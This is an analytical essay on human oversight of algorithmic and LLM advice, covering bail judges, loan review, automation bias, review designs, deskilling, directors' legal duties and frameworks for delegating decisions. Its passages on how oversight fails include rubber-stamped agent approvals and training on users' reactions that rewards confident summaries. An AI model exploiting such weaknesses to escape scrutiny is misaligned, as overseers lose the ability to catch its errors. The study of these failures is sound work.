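The good judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants whose files looked much the same, so a court could not have identified them from the override rate alone. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The others also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing that one defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants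 who had no connection to him.

The explanation for the good judges' success is only suggestive, but it is fairly clear that an organisation does better if it finds out whose overrides are good than if it lets everyone overrule the software, or no one. A court or a large lender can find this out because each reviewer decides hundreds of similar cases. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study, who adjusted credit limits with a slider, also did best where they knew something the model did not.

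### Does oversight only provide cover?

Green (2022) reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the promise of oversight makes matters worse by making a faulty tool look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

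Suppose a city is considering software that wrongly stops 100 of every 1,000 benefit payments. The council would normally reject it, but approves it because the vendor points out that a caseworker will check every stopped payment. If she restores only 10 of the 100, most of the errors remain, and the agency can blame her for confirming the decision when a family goes without money.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation may protect judges from blame, because they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge who is lenient for that reason is not independently checking the recommendation.

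One reply to Green is that human review fails because it is badly designed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, people had no practice, judged about 30 cases in one session and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any feedback on results. People who don't know how often the AI is wrong, or on which cases, can hardly learn when to overrule it. A meta-analysis of such experiments may therefore underestimate what trained reviewers could do in a real job.

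Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also blame design in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that AI companies tell users to check the output but give them almost no means of doing so. A person supervising an AI agent may have to follow its plan, the tools it uses and a long record of its reasoning, all produced faster than she can read.

Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that review might work. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it, and would then have the public decide whether to accept the tool. His critics could accept the first condition without giving up their view, but they would still disagree with him about what to do until the evidence exists. Green would hold the tool back, whereas most laws let an organisation use it as long as a person is nominally in charge. Green's position seems stronger where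 a wrong decision does serious harm and the tool offers little benefit. It is weaker where the alternative is a person deciding alone, since in the meta-analyses people with AI did better than people without it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who reads the machine's answer first tends to start from it and look for reasons to agree. If she has to record her own answer first, she can compare the machine's answer with it.

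Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click a button to see it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others.

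Making people think first may have another drawback, because they can become attached to their own answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 datasets in which people judged skin lesions, fake videos, news headlines and similar cases. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

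Out of 100 cases, only the AI was right in about 21 and only the person in about 13. At those rates, people rejected good advice in about 14 cases and accepted bad advice in about 3. People who already had a view therefore made far more mistakes by sticking to it than by deferring to the AI. A design that protects people's first answers could easily make this worse if the AI is usually right.

### Asking a second person

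Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a way round both problems. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without the AI's influence.

| Disagreements in 100 cases | Correct after the first person sees the advice | Correct after a second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21 cases) | 7 | 15 |
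| AI wrong, first person right (13 cases) | 10 | 6 |

The second person did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. Across all 10 datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. But it did worse when the AI was wrong. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, so the second person frequently made the same mistake.

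If the errors of the two people and the AI were independent, the share of correct decisions would be

*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

where *h* is how often each person is right alone and *a* is how often the AI is right. If loan officers are right on 70% of files and the software on 80%, the method gets about 83% right, more than either alone. If the software is right on 90%, the method gets about 87%, and the lender would do better to leave the officers out. A second reviewer cannot rescue a review by people who are much less accurate than the machine.

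The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so a lender whose staff judge 1,000 files would need another 220 to 490 reviews. It could give those to its best employees, which raised accuracy considerably in the study. However, the researchers calculated the results from answers that people had already given separately. Someone actually asked to break a tie, knowing that two earlier judgements conflicted, might behave differently. The method also works only for questions with a small number of possible answers.

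### Explanations and stated confidence

Showing reviewers the software's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. An explanation may still help a reviewer spot a faulty reason, and a confidence level can let her spend her time on the doubtful cases. In their newer meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This could be a coincidence, because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

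Explanations may help only people who also get feedback. In the re-analysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues, people who worked with an AI and got explanations without feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, *g* was about +0.3, though the true effect could well be zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

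An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, cites research on disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. In other studies, explanations that gave the case for and against an answer reduced over-reliance, but people then rejected more good advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* concludes that showing a confidence figure doesn't reliably help people decide when to trust the AI.

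A lender can at least compare its software's stated confidence with how past loans turned out, but the pump manufacturer's board would have no such record for checking an LLM's stated confidence of 85% about an acquisition.

Explanations and confidence figures are easy to add because software produces them automatically. But the reviewer has to read them, and a long explanation may leave her less time to look at the case itself.

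### Planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by deliberately adding mistakes to the material they check. A lender might change the income on a few loan files each week and count how many changes its staff notice. Airports do something similar, using scanners that insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses an error should get a break, a different task or more training.

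Planting errors measures a reviewer's attention directly, which an override rate can't do, and it gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert on days when the software makes no real mistakes. But it takes many planted errors to estimate one person's catch rate. If an employee catches 15 of 20, her true rate could be from about 55% to 95%. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before it affects an applicant. And the test covers only the mistakes someone thought to plant, so a reviewer may get very good at spotting altered incomes while missing other kinds of error.

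Mitchell and her co-authors propose planted errors as one of many remedies but do not test how much any of them improves decisions.

### Training and accountability

Training people about automation bias did not reduce errors of omission in the flight experiments. Teaching people what the machine is good and bad at seems more promising, and *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a study in which such training helped. Angelova and her co-authors suggest teaching bail judges which facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as a defendant's finances, predict misconduct, but nobody has yet shown that this would improve the weaker judges' decisions. Training also takes staff away from their work, and an organisation has to repeat it whenever the software changes enough to make different mistakes.

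Making reviewers answer for their decisions can change those decisions without improving the results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

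The judges had good reason to be cautious. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and he commits a violent crime, her election opponent will use it against her, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble. Holding people accountable for visible mistakes therefore encourages them to agree with the machine, at least when it recommends caution. An employer could instead judge reviewers on a random sample of their decisions, including those where nothing went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the output, as the car lender's underwriters did when it paid them for each contract.

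### Long advice with no right answer

Most of these tests used questions with a few possible answers. Even the written explanations about disinformation led to a judgement of true or false. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of any of the remedies on something like a 40-page report recommending an acquisition.

The food-waste and Nvidia experiments described earlier come close to testing whether it helps to decide first. In both, everyone made a plan or forecast before anyone could consult an AI. The executives who used ChatGPT still became overconfident, but since nobody skipped this step, we can't tell whether it helped.

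A long report also contains many claims, and a reviewer can agree with the conclusion without having checked any of them. Dividing the work may help. One employee could compare every figure with the accounts, another could ring the competitor's customers, and the directors could focus on whether the two companies would fit together. In the newer meta-analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

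*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less encouraging results when it compared two kinds of help on 122 questions about which the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two best answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right, but no more accurate when it was wrong. Dividing each question into smaller ones, without showing the AI's answer, left people about as accurate as they had been without help. This second method carried less risk of over-reliance, but that may be simply because it gave people very little advice.

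*Human-AI Complementarity* also cites a study in which people who could follow the AI's work step by step accepted fewer wrong answers but were more likely to reject right ones. A board that makes its staff check every line of a report might well see the same effect, and could drop a good acquisition over a few trivial errors in the appendix.

### Losing the skill that review needs

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation. A machine takes over the ordinary work and leaves people to deal with its failures, but people who no longer do the ordinary work lose the skill to deal with failures.

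A study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors' unaided performance can decline soon after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system's introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

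The study was not randomised, so different patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors found growths by themselves, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. But the two skills overlap, because a doctor who relies on the AI to highlight growths still needs to spot any it misses.

Mitchell and colleagues expect AI agents to cause the same problem in other kinds of work, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent may ask its user to approve dozens of steps in an afternoon. Nearly all of them are harmless, so the user stops reading them, much as Citigroup's traders learned to dismiss their warnings. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and felt so distant from the finished code that they had trouble fixing simple faults in it.

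They also describe how this could make the agents worse. Companies often train AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a confident summary in three seconds and sends back a careful one that lists uncertainties, the training rewards confident summaries. Later versions then give her even less reason to look closely. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

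To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while it is still working. That difference is real, but much of their evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from self-reports and early studies, and a programmer who has used agents for five years may have learned where to look for problems.

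Few directors buy companies often enough to become very skilled at it, so the risk of losing skill at the pump manufacturer is greater among the junior analysts who used to build the financial models. If an LLM builds them instead, the analysts will not learn which assumptions usually turn out to be wrong, and in ten years the board will have nobody with that knowledge to consult.

The obvious remedy is to keep doing some of the work without the machine. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted exercises and moving people between assisted and unassisted tasks. This takes time, and some of the unassisted decisions will be worse. A lender could have its staff judge one file in twenty before they see the software's score, and still use the score to decide the clear cases. The lender would also learn from those files how accurate its staff are on their own, which it needs to know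 to tell whether their review improves anything.

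## Who answers for a strategic decision based on AI advice?

In Delaware, Britain and Australia, the directors answer for an acquisition, whether the advice came from a banker or an LLM. But courts rarely hold them liable for a bad one, because judges look mainly at how the board reached its decision rather than at how the purchase turned out.

Article 22 of the GDPR and the high-risk rules of the AI Act protect people who are assessed by software, so they seldom apply when a board votes to buy a company. They might apply later if the buyer used software to choose which employees to dismiss. Company law and the company's own rules are the main checks on the board. Directors generally owe their duties to the company, so usually only the company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can enforce them, not a worker who loses his job after a foolish merger.

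### Informed directors

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies. Under its business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a disastrous acquisition will generally lose unless they can rebut that presumption. The rule makes sense for decisions that nobody can judge from a single result.

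The best-known case in which directors lost this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The board of Trans Union, which leased railway wagons, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, spoke for 20 minutes. The directors saw no valuation and had not read the merger agreement. The offer was well above the market price, but Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they never asked where the $55 came from. It was based on estimates of what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, not on a study of the company's worth.

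The pump manufacturer's directors could make the same mistake even with much more documentation. Suppose the LLM arrives at the €200 million price by valuing the competitor at ten times its annual operating profit of €20 million. A director asks where the multiple of ten came from and learns that the LLM based it on the sale prices of companies that make pumps with built-in software. If ordinary pump makers sell for seven times operating profit, the competitor is worth €140 million.

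The Trans Union directors were personally liable, but a board that repeated their mistake today would probably pay nothing. In 1986 Delaware began to let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have done so.

### Can an LLM count as an expert?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom the directors reasonably believe to be an expert on the matter. An LLM is not an officer, an employee or, on an ordinary reading, a person. Its developer is legally a person, but has not studied the pump industry or given the board an opinion.

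The National Law Review raises the same question about California, where the statute lists officers, employees, lawyers, accountants and other persons with relevant expertise. Business Law Today notes that Delaware directors must themselves be "natural persons". In 2014 a venture capital firm claimed to have appointed a program called Vital to its board, but Vital had no vote, and Delaware law would not have allowed the appointment.

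The gap may matter less than it seems, because an LLM's work usually reaches the board through a person. If the finance director uses an LLM to value the competitor, checks the result and presents it as her own, the board is relying on an officer. If she forwards it unread, the directors' protection is doubtful once they know or ought to suspect that she didn't read it. The directors in *Van Gorkom* also invoked section 141(e), but the court said it did not protect blind reliance. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) applies that distinction to AI systems that monitor a company's risks. Directors need not understand such a system's mathematics, but they must make a good-faith effort to have it validated and supervised.

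No court seems to have decided whether an LLM can be an expert under section 141(e). Directors also have a related duty to oversee a company's risks. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk.

Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to compare their own decisions with their company's AI predictions. This could put pressure on directors to follow the AI. A director who votes against a purchase that the LLM recommended may worry about looking careless if a rival buys the target and prospers. The business judgment rule should protect her if she can give her reasons, but agreeing with the LLM takes less explanation.

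### Britain and Australia

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, so they may take advice but must make up their own minds about it. Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and more from a director who has more knowledge or experience. A director who once ran a pension fund would have to examine the competitor's pension deficit more carefully than a colleague from marketing would.

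Britain has no close equivalent of section 141(e), though a court may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably. After the hidden losses of a trader in Singapore destroyed Barings bank in 1995, a judge disqualified three of its former directors and held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it. That principle applies at least as well to tasks delegated to software.

Australia's leading case is *ASIC v Healey* (2011), brought by the country's companies regulator. The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved accounts that showed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. Although managers had prepared the accounts and PwC had audited them, the judge held that each director had to read the accounts and understand them well enough to notice a mistake about debts the board already knew of.

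The directors pointed to the mass of papers they had received, and the judge replied that a board can control how much information it gets. This part of the ruling matters more now that an LLM can turn a ten-page briefing into 200 pages in a minute. The court publicly found that the non-executive directors had broken the law, but it did not fine or ban them.

Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on employees, professional advisers and certain others was reasonable, but only if she acted in good faith and assessed the information independently. The list, like Delaware's, describes people, and even if a court added LLMs to it, a director who had only read the LLM's summary would have trouble showing that she had assessed the information independently.

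### A chief executive and his chatbot

The most detailed court record of an executive acting on an LLM's advice is *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a judgment of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough, and agreed that its three leaders would keep control of the studio's operations.

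In May 2025, Krafton's finance staff forecast an extra payment of about $192 million. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought Krafton had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". A colleague warned him that dismissing the three leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT, which also told him that the payment would be hard to cancel. He set up a task force at its suggestion. ChatGPT later wrote him a strategy in case negotiations failed, which included taking control of the studio's publishing rights and addressing its fans directly.

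Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month and then dismissed all three leaders. In March 2026 the judge ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She gave the studio's chief executive his job back and extended the period for earning the extra payment, with any damages to be decided later.

This was a contract case, so it does not settle what directors owe their own company. It also did not test whether AI advice could excuse the dismissals, because Krafton defended them on other grounds, which the judge found to be pretexts. It is not a clear example of automation bias, since Kim asked for a plan after both his colleague and the chatbot had raised the main objection. A board reading an LLM's recommendation therefore needs to know what the chief executive asked for.

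### The Financial Stability Board's advice

Official guidance on AI for boards has come mainly from financial regulators. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates their work internationally, consulted in June 2026 on 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The practices are not binding and deal mainly with how a firm adopts AI, not with directors who ask an LLM which rival to buy.

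Under the Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a firm's board sets limits on AI use, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. Human oversight counts as meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Firms should investigate when staff consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changes. Even where machines do most of the monitoring, the firm and its people remain accountable, much as a trading firm remains responsible for an algorithm it bought.

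The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The final version also drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The draft used that phrase about internal controls, not legal status, but it was unfortunate because an agent, unlike an employee, can't be at fault. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final text still gives boards the key role in setting a firm's approach to AI.

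### What the pump manufacturer's board should do

The directors can't check every line of the LLM's report, but they can make sure a person answers for each claim the price depends on. Doing so also brings them closer to the protection of section 141(e), which covers reliance on officers and carefully chosen experts.

| Claim in the LLM's report | Who answers for it | How that person could check it |
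|---|---|---|
| The competitor is worth €200 million | Finance director | Value it again using recent sales of ordinary pump makers |
| Its pension fund is sound | Outside actuary | Calculate the deficit from the fund's own records |
| The merger will save €12 million a year | Operations director | List the parts both companies could share and ask suppliers for prices |
| Its customers will stay | Sales director | Speak to the ten largest, once confidentiality allows |

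The board should ask which documents the LLM was given, what was missing, and how the chief executive worded his question. It could also have someone else ask the question again, listing "keep the money" as the first option. This takes little effort, and if the recommendation changes, the directors have reason to think it depends on how the question is asked.

The directors alone have to decide what the purchase is for, how much the company can afford to lose, and the price at which they would walk away. Before the vote, each director should be able to explain, without referring to the report, why the competitor is worth the price and what would make the merger fail.

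Appointing a director who knows about AI is not a clear remedy. A memo summarised in The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) warns that the other directors may defer to the expert and lose their incentive to learn. They could then be relying on one colleague's opinion of the LLM rather than on the LLM itself.

The company should keep the prompts, the model's name and version, the documents it was given, its answers and any errors that staff found. The minutes should give the directors' own reasons and the alternatives they rejected. In a private submission, *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, Devin proposes that firms keep evidence of why they were justified, at the time of the decision, in relying on a particular AI output. Such evidence is more useful than a general policy on AI because a shareholder who sues will ask about a specific purchase.

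Such records can also hurt the company. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing*, a law firm's article, describes board records as both the claimant's main evidence and the company's main defence. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* similarly concludes from the Krafton case that a company may have to give its opponent any prompts that were not part of getting legal advice from a lawyer. Executives may therefore be tempted to keep no records, but Kim had to admit at trial that he had deleted relevant chats, which is unlikely to have helped him.

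Another weakness of records as evidence of care is that an LLM can now produce a long valuation, a list of risks and minutes describing a searching debate for directors who barely understand the decision. The Trans Union directors understood as little, but they had almost no papers, and their ignorance was easy to see. A court that looked only at an LLM-written file could mistake it for proof of an informed decision, so it would have to question the directors themselves.

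### Misplaced blame and convenient excuses

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled. Elish compares the nearest human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a control panel light led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. They also include the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left confused pilots to fly by hand. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that American rules hold pilots legally responsible even while software is flying the plane.

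An Observer column on the blog Memex applies the idea to the safety driver in a self-driving Uber. Arizona prosecutors charged her, but not Uber, over a 2018 death, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management.

These cases show that the person closest to a failure can get the blame, but Elish chose them because they were striking, so they don't show how often this happens. In the trading failures described earlier, regulators fined Knight and Citigroup, not just the employee closest to the mistake.

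The pump manufacturer's directors also have weeks to decide, whereas a pilot may have seconds to react, and they can hire advisers or refuse to buy. Elish's argument fits their staff better. If the finance director gets the LLM's 40-page report on Thursday and has to confirm the valuation by Friday, she will take the blame for a figure she had no real chance to check. Assigning people responsibility for claims, as the table above does, could put her in that position if the board doesn't also give them time to check.

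The opposite worry is that directors will use the AI's advice as an excuse. There is some evidence of this motive. Some executives in Meissner and Keding's study left decisions to an AI system partly to reduce their own risk, and Albright thinks that recommendations shield bail judges from blame. The excuse has fared poorly as a legal defence so far. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

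For directors, the evidence favours the second worry, but only modestly, because nobody has studied who gets blamed after an acquisition that an AI recommended. Directors have too much control to be good examples of Elish's problem. They are also unlikely to owe damages, so blaming the AI only has to satisfy shareholders, not a court. Both worries could come true in one company if the chairman tells shareholders that the model's assessment of the market was wrong and then dismisses the analyst who ran it.

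## Where should the line be drawn?

Most of the proposed rules depend on whether anyone can check a decision and limit the damage if it is wrong. By that standard, software can place orders and make most first decisions on loans, within limits that people set, but a board should make the final decision on an acquisition. Other arguments for human control are based on who sets the goal and who bears the consequences. Better AI weakens the argument that people should stay in charge because they are more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the argument that they should choose the goal.

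### Routine and novel decisions

In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) divided decisions into programmed and non-programmed ones. According to LibreTexts' online textbook *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*, programmed decisions recur, so an organisation can develop rules for them, while non-programmed decisions are new and need thought. Buying a competitor is a non-programmed decision. A market maker's order is programmed, and a car loan usually is too, except when no rule anticipated the applicant's circumstances.

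The boundary moves as organisations learn. *The Impact of Computers on Management* describes how a large manufacturer prepared its payroll before it had computers. The company specified the steps and assigned them to particular employees in a fixed order, so the task became programmed while people still did all of it. Acquisitions can become programmed too. A company that buys 20 local plumbing firms a year will probably develop a checklist and a pricing formula.

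But routine decisions aren't always safe. Knight Capital's router was splitting ordinary customer orders on the morning the firm lost more than $460 million. Software is also no longer limited to routine decisions. An LLM will recommend a purchase that nobody has considered before, and Simon's distinction doesn't help a board decide whether to trust the recommendation.

### When experience deserves trust

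Managers often make novel decisions by intuition. Simon saw intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory, a view the management scholar Henry Mintzberg began to question in his *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977). The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later used Simon's definition to work out when intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement fails, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts who got things right, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

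Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must offer reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them. Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions and could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Picking shares does not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting does not meet it either. In a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers.

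A person can meet the conditions for one task but not another. Auditors may judge unpaid invoices well but miss signs of fraud. Likewise, the pump manufacturer's finance director may judge the competitor's stock levels reliably but be no better than anyone else at predicting whether the two sales teams will cooperate.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. A chief executive who distrusts a new pump and gives it no sales staff will likewise see it sell poorly and conclude that he was right.

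Confidence doesn't help people tell good intuitions from bad ones, because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good the information is. This should worry anyone reading an LLM's report, where the information usually fits together very well.

These conditions concern when to trust a person, and if they aren't met, it doesn't follow that a machine should decide. According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, fixed rules do better than people in very predictable situations and in those with only weak cues. Weak cues favour a formula because it applies them the same way every time. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients. The models were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians they copied.

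Goldberg had data on 861 patients, and a lender has data on thousands of loans. A manufacturer making its first large acquisition has no comparable set of cases, so it has little reason to trust either its directors' instincts or the LLM's recommendation.

### Prediction and judgement about what matters

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb instead separate prediction from judgement in a decision. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a borrower will default. They use "judgement" to mean working out how much each possible result matters. Machines make prediction easier, which leaves people to supply the judgement. In slides on this work, Gans (2017) used the example of radiology, where better predictions from scans lead to fewer invasive examinations.

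The lender in the earlier example earned €1,000 from a borrower who repaid and lost €5,000 from one who defaulted, so its software refused applicants with a 20% risk of default. Suppose the lender is a cooperative whose members decide that refusing a borrower who would have repaid does her €500 of harm. Lending to someone who repays is now worth €1,500, and lending to an applicant with a 20% risk is worth an average of 0.8 × 1,500 − 0.2 × 5,000, a gain of €200 instead of a loss. The cooperative would therefore accept this applicant, even though her predicted risk is the same.

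This split works well for loans, but someone still has to make the judgements. Gans considered what happens if people judge worse as they oversee more kinds of situation. It may then be better to give the machine authority over some of them. An employee may carefully weigh the harms for one type of car loan, but if she has to do it for 40 products in six countries, she'll probably accept the software's default values.

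Software can also learn to predict people's judgements from their past choices. This would save the employee time, but it would copy her prejudices along with her values.

Prediction and judgement are harder to separate in an acquisition. A forecast that a merger will save €12 million a year may assume that the company closes a factory. Whether it would do so depends on what the directors care about, so they cannot wait for the forecast before making that judgement.

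### Who should hold authority?

The choice of who makes a decision should take into account how people react to losing authority, as well as who is more accurate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give the final say to an AI or to an employee. In the model, the AI's choices fit the employer's goals better, but the employee makes more effort to learn about the options if she has authority.

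Suppose loan software makes ten mistakes in 100 files and an attentive employee catches six, leaving four. The lender then improves the software, which now makes only five mistakes. The employee finds that her work rarely changes anything and stops reading the files, so all five remain. In the model, an employer who needs the employee's effort may therefore do better by letting her decide, spending less on making the AI reliable, or even choosing a biased AI.

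Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the four arrangements that follow from the model. The employer can replace the person with a nearly perfect AI. If a less reliable AI is in charge, people correct its mistakes, which works best when it makes enough of them to keep people alert. The other two arrangements leave the person in charge. The AI may support her, for example by ranking loan applications without deciding them, or deliberately recommend things she dislikes so that she has a reason to investigate for herself.

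The first arrangement suits the order, because human effort on a single order adds nothing. The third suits loans where employees have information that the software lacks, though it also gives their biases more influence. For the acquisition, the model supports leaving the decision to the board even if the LLM is somewhat better at valuing companies, provided the directors use their authority to investigate.

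That is a large condition. The model is theoretical and includes no measurements of how hard people worked. Directors already have full authority over acquisitions, yet Trans Union's board sold the company after a two-hour meeting. It is also hard to defend keeping loan software worse than it could be, because applicants would suffer for the lender's difficulty in motivating its staff.

### The two ladders

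The most recent framework comes from the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates how hard a task is from how much freedom an organisation should give an AI to do it. It ranks difficulty on a scale called the causal ladder, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The examples below apply this scale to the pump manufacturer.

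| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if X continues? | How many pumps will we sell next year? |
| 2 | What happens if we do X? | What would a 5% price cut do to sales? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did Y instead? | Could we charge by the litre, as engine makers charge by the hour? |
| 4 | What would make Z possible? | What kind of business would let a factory never think about pumps again? |

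The step from the first level to the second is easy to miss. In the essay's example, analysts at the delivery company DoorDash might see that customers with discount coupons buy more, and conclude that the company should send out more coupons. But many of those customers would have bought anyway, so only coupons for the others bring in extra sales.

AI is strongest at the first level. At the third, people and LLMs seem to make opposite mistakes. A study by Sen and colleagues in the same issue found that people often overlook a useful analogy from another industry but rarely misapply one, while LLMs find nearly all the useful analogies along with many that don't fit. This is a reason to have an LLM propose analogies and a person reject most of them.

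The second scale, the delegation ladder, has four tiers of increasing authority. The AI gathers information as an analyst, makes recommendations as an associate, makes recurring decisions within limits as a unit manager, and makes major commitments as a chief executive. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues expect moving up a tier to depend on four conditions, which the table applies to the three decisions.

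| Condition | Order | Loan | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can score the decisions repeatedly | Yes, within days | For accepted applicants, after a year or more | Hardly |
| They can limit or undo the damage | Yes, with good controls | Mostly, since each loan is small | No |
| They can state what "good" means | Profit within risk limits | In part, since profit leaves out harm to the refused | Directors may disagree |
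| Someone answers for the result | The trading firm | The lender, sometimes also the credit agency | The directors |

Somebody answers for the result in all three cases, so the differences between them depend mostly on the first three conditions. The ladders also rank acquisitions differently. The essay puts evaluating an acquisition at the second causal level, because companies have bought competitors many times before, but puts merger decisions in the top tier of delegation. AI may therefore get quite good at evaluating acquisitions long before a board has grounds to let it decide on them.

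The framework is more useful for predicting what organisations will do than for deciding what they should do. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues point out that competition quickly moved trading decisions to machines once results showed that machines did better. Knight's router met the first condition, but the firm had not made sure it could limit the damage.

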